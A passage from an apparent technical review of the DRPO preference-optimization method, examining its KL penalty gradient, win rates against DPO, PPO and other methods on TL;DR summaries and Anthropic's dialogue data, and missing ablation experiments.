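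The code may weaken this effect. It correctly estimates KL(π ‖ b̂) by averaging b̂/π − 1 − log(b̂/π) over responses sampled from π. But if the software differentiates this formula while holding the samples fixed, the expected gradient is that of the reverse divergence, KL(b̂ ‖ π). The reverse divergence penalises π for assigning low probability to responses that are likely under b̂, and gives a smaller penalty for responses to which b̂ wrongly assigns low probability.

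The table shows both penalties in the three-response example, with β = 0.04 and a perfect preference model. The mistaken b̂ is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05).

| Reference | Penalty | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | KL(π ‖ reference) | 0.093 | 0.298 | 0.609 | 0.655 |
| b̂ | KL(π ‖ reference) | 0.165 | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.589 |
| b | KL(reference ‖ π) | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.689 | 0.660 |
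| b̂ | KL(reference ‖ π) | 0.187 | 0.133 | 0.680 | 0.648 |

The wrong reference lowers reward by 0.066 under the stated penalty but by only 0.012 under the penalty whose gradient the formula produces. So part of DRPO's tolerance of a wrong reference could come from this difference in penalty rather than from the doubly robust estimate.

### Results on summaries and dialogue

For summarization, Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR preferences. The reference was the CleanRL model trained on filtered summaries, so this was their test of a wrong reference. For dialogue, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a reference fitted to both preferred and rejected responses. They regard this dataset as a test of a wrong preference model, because earlier work suggests that its labels contain noise the Bradley-Terry model doesn't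 capture.

They ran DRPO with two kinds of preference model. DRPO-BT uses the same Bradley-Terry reward model as PPO, and DRPO-GPM uses a general preference model that allows cyclic preferences. The main text names GPT-4o as the judge, but the appendix names GPT-4o-mini.

On TL;DR, both versions of DRPO substantially outperformed DPO and PPO. The middle column of the table gives DRPO-BT's win rates against seven other methods on TL;DR. The last column comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compared the dialogue models with the SFT model they started from, and the results were adjusted for response length. DRPO used the general preference model in that test.

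| Method | DRPO's win rate against it, TL;DR | Its win rate against the SFT model, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 90.0% | 73.6% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% | 92.2% |
| RSO | 69.5% | 80.6% |
| rDPO | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| ORPO | 57.5% | 75.9% |
| DPO | | 83.9% |
| DRPO | | 86.4% |

Contrastive preference optimization is also abbreviated CPO but is unrelated to Lin and colleagues' method. Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO are versions of DPO designed for noisy labels.

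All seven TL;DR figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 comparisons each. If so, the 95% interval for the result against ORPO runs from about 51% to 64%. The result against IPO is too large to be due to chance, but IPO used default settings, so its training may have gone badly.

On the dialogue data, DRPO-BT won 57% of comparisons with PPO and performed about as well as DPO, while DRPO-GPM did best. The ranking was similar at lower sampling temperatures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DRPO led DPO by 2.5 points with the length adjustment and by less than one point without it, and Dr. DPO was clearly ahead of both. Xu and colleagues expect that a preference model that accounts for label noise would improve DRPO.

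On the dialogue data, DRPO's results differed between the version that used the Bradley-Terry model and the version that used a better preference model. The difference would have been small if the correction had removed the Bradley-Terry model's errors, so either the correction was incomplete or b̂ was wrong as well. Both are likely, given the clipping and the changing mixture of models that wrote Anthropic's data.

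### Did robustness to the reference cause the gains?

Besides treating the reference differently, DRPO trains on new responses from the current policy and scores them with a separate preference model, while DPO does neither. Experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues showed that training on new responses can produce large gains even when the reference is exactly right. New responses could therefore also explain DRPO's advantage over DPO on TL;DR.

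PPO is a closer comparison, because it also trains on new responses and shares DRPO-BT's reward model. But Xu and colleagues classify PPO as robust to a misspecified reference. If they are right, a misspecified reference can't explain why DRPO beat PPO on TL;DR.

One possible explanation is the correction, which could repair errors in the reward model. Another is the objective. PPO maximises the reward, so a response with an extremely high score can dominate training, whereas DRPO-BT maximises a probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. Xu and colleagues report that PPO on the dialogue data tended to collapse into repeating high-reward tokens, a failure that a bounded objective should reduce. The optimisation settings also differed. For PPO, the researchers searched over three penalty strengths on both tasks, and also over learning rates for dialogue, where they chose a very low one for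 stability.

The methods that use no reference model give mixed evidence on whether a wrong reference is the problem. If it were, these methods should do better than those that use one. ORPO fits this prediction, since it came closest to DRPO on TL;DR, but contrastive preference optimization lost 90% of its comparisons.

The summarization results are also harder to interpret because the judge is told to prefer the shorter summary as long as it is clear and keeps the main idea. The filtered reference gives too little probability to long summaries, so its error pushes policies towards what the judge prefers. A harder test would use a reference whose error doesn't do this, such as one that gives too little probability to short summaries.

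One missing experiment is to run DRPO without the weighted correction, keeping the new responses, the preference model and the penalty. Any difference from full DRPO would show what the correction adds. Another is to train DRPO and DPO with several references, including one fitted to the unfiltered responses, while keeping the data and the preference model fixed. If DRPO is more robust, its results should vary less than DPO's. The developer would also need to change b̂ in the weights while keeping the same model in the penalty, to separate the effect of the denominator from that of the anchor.
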